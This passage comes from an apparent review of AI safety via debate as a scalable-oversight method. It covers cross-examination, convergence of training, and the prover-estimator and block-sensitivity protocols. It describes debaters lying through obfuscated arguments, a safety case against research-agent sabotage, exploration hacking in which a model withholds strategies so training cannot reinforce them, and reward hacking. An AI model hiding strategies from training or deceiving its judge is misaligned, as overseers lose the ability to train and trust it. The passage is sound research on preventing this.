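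Barnes and Christiano also tested debate with people arguing about physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they studied. They conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins. A system could establish any such conclusion without an opponent by writing out a proof.

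### Copies that cannot communicate

Perfect recall is easier to achieve. A language model can reread the transcript before each statement, so it has access to everything it has said and seen as long as the transcript fits into its input. Some debate rules are designed to remove this access.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, introduced cross-examination to stop liars from exploiting ambiguous words. In their example, a liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. It can argue that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if "between" includes 5, but then the argument counts 5 twice. The liar would like to see which part its opponent attacks before choosing whether "between" includes 5.

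Cross-examination saves a copy of a debater right after it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so its answer cannot depend on which part the opponent attacked.

If we treat a debater and its copies as one player, that player has imperfect recall. A copy, like a teammate in a separate room, can't tell which moves the player has since made in the main debate, so the histories that differ only in those moves belong to the same information set. Barnes and colleagues also designed a version for teams of two people, in which one teammate leaves the room and later answers the same question from the earlier context alone.

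Lying is harder for a debater when its copies can be questioned without remembering the rest of the debate. Suppose the debaters disagree about a computation whose memory is too large to describe in a message. Without cross-examination, the liar can keep changing its account of the memory as the dispute moves. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the liar for any single bit at any step. The copy's answer cannot depend on where the dispute has moved, so the liar has to commit to one complete history, which must contain a false step. If the copies answer inconsistently, repeating the question can expose them. For example, if each copy independently answers 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 otherwise, there is about a 97 percent chance that ten copies will not all agree.

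Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Refereed games with a forgetful yes-prover also have the power of NEXP, and the linear program cannot solve them. Obfuscated arguments remain a problem because the NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge to optimal play, and they worried about cycles. Both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier versions can help but doesn't guarantee convergence. Counterfactual regret minimization handles changing strategies by averaging them, but averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their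 behavior.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work. The first of the argument's four main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. A policy here covers all questions, not just one debate.

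Buhl and colleagues assume this for the sketch and say what evidence is missing. Their best evidence is that leader-follower equilibria can be found in polynomial time for games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. They think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, so that people don't see it. They call the lack of a reliable safeguard a major gap.

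One proposed test is to freeze one debater, train its opponent further, and see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. This resembles measuring exploitability in poker, but it gives only a lower bound on the debater's exploitability, because training may have missed a better reply.

### Guarantees for bounded debaters

Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, is an attempt to defeat obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected an error in the main theorem. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her answer into q subclaims. The estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. She gains points if his next estimates move in the direction she predicted and loses points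 if they move the other way. After d levels, a human judges the last claim.

Suppose one of the q subclaims is false and neither player can tell which. Bob can give each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice then cannot find a probability that is clearly wrong, so she gains very little by hiding the error.

The protocol needs arguments that do not depend too heavily on any one subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a claim needs the support of most studies and two-thirds support it, ρ is about 4. If any false step invalidates a proof with q steps, ρ is q.

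The theorem concerns a zero-sum game in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his reply. If Alice can answer the subclaims and her arguments are stable on almost all questions, she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium with this order of play, provided each player's payoff is within less than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the best possible. For ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.01, that margin is about 0.00004 points, on a scale where the last level is worth at most one point. Training would therefore have to come very close to equilibrium before the theorem guaranteed 95 percent accuracy.

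Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's and may need more computation. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to stay small. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has during training.

In October 2026 Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice now says whether each subclaim is true or false. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim at random to examine further. He picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, which he gets from a small linear program. The program minimizes the sum of all the weights while requiring every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion to have a total weight of at least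 1. This minimum sum is called the fractional block sensitivity.

For example, Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false too, so Bob can check one at random and find an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 percent. If she instead claims that only 50 papers support it, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

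If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses each run with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever she does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so 293 runs catch her with 99 percent probability. Checking every final claim could mean examining 99³ = 970,299 of them. If Alice is honest and has a stable argument that she can fully answer, she wins every run, so repetition does not hurt her.

| | Original debate | Prover-estimator debate | Block-sensitivity debate |
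|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Unlimited | Limited, but Bob may need much more than Alice | Limited, and Bob need not know which subclaims are false |
| Guarantee | Correct verdict under optimal play | Alice is right with probability above 1 − 5ε near a leader-follower equilibrium | A wrong Alice loses each run with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ |
| Applies to | Each question in PSPACE | Questions on average | Each question |

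Li, Xun and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both players. This is literally true for Alice when she has a winning honest argument, because no other strategy can do better. Bob could sometimes do better in a single run by going straight to an error he knows about, but with enough repetitions his prescribed strategy wins almost always. Finding that strategy doesn't require computing an equilibrium. In principle, Bob could be an ordinary program, and only Alice would need to be trained.

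Both newer protocols can reject a correct answer if Alice has no stable argument for it. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as an oracle can do substantially better, because the number of human judgments needed to find errors reliably grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ.

### Learning when the moves cannot be listed

An alphabet of 27 characters allows about 10³⁵⁸ statements of 250 characters, too many for any algorithm to store a regret for each one. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how to minimize regret in games this large using an oracle that finds good replies.

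An oracle that returns the best reply to the opponent's past moves is not enough in general. In matching pennies, for example, an opponent could predict these replies and win every round. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2005 method adds a random bonus to each possible move's score before choosing the best move. With N possible moves, its total regret after T rounds is at most proportional to √(T ln N). For 250-character statements, ln N is only about 824. Ignoring constants, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 82,000 rounds, and the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium as it falls.

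The calculation counts each call to the oracle as one step, however hard the best reply is to find. It also treats a statement as a complete strategy, but in a debate with many rounds even ln N can be exponentially large. Chen and colleagues add an algorithm for games that are not zero-sum, but for debate they rely on the older method.

Their experiment used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, and only the debaters had access to the passage. One argued for the right answer and the other for a plausible wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave them a probability for each answer. The researchers added random noise to these probabilities, made the debaters' word choice more random, or did both.

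The judge chose the right answer more often with either kind of noise than without any, and most often with both. The improvement from combining them was barely significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test), and would not be significant after correcting for testing three versions. The experiment trained no models, so it tested whether noise helps during a debate, but not whether debaters learn to play an equilibrium.

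### What an equilibrium result tells a trainer

The argument for using the theory as a guide is that training rewards whatever wins, so if a protocol's best strategy is to lie, better training makes the debaters more likely to lie. Obfuscated arguments exposed such a flaw before anyone had trained powerful debaters, and the newer protocols change the rules to remove it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Alice's average payoff can show whether training has succeeded, because their theorem limits how much she can get by giving wrong answers. The limit assumes that Bob plays well enough, so the test could mislead if Bob is poorly trained.

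Some experiments suggest that debate is a useful training target even without a proof of convergence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that self-play has improved judges' accuracy, and that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended.

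*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory of debate should center on learning rather than equilibria. People who cannot compute the right answers need a training process that teaches a model to compute them, and a way to check that the model has learned to do so. An equilibrium theorem provides neither, because it describes where successful training ends without showing that real training gets there. Even at an equilibrium, optimal play leaves many messages undetermined, especially those of a debater who is bound to lose.

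Small changes to the rules can also reverse the equilibrium outcome. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies debaters who choose in turn between a true and a false answer. Each wants the human to select it from among those who gave the winning answer. They also slightly prefer the human to be wrong, but the truth is slightly easier to support. All the debaters tell the truth if their number is even, but all lie if it is odd, because ties are then impossible and the truth's small advantage only matters in a tie. These predictions require every debater to anticipate all later choices correctly, which is a strong assumption about trained models.

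*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most positive results for debate come from experiments in which the judge cannot see the source material. Debaters who can quote that material may help the judge simply by supplying missing facts. These results are therefore weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning, which is the case debate was proposed for.
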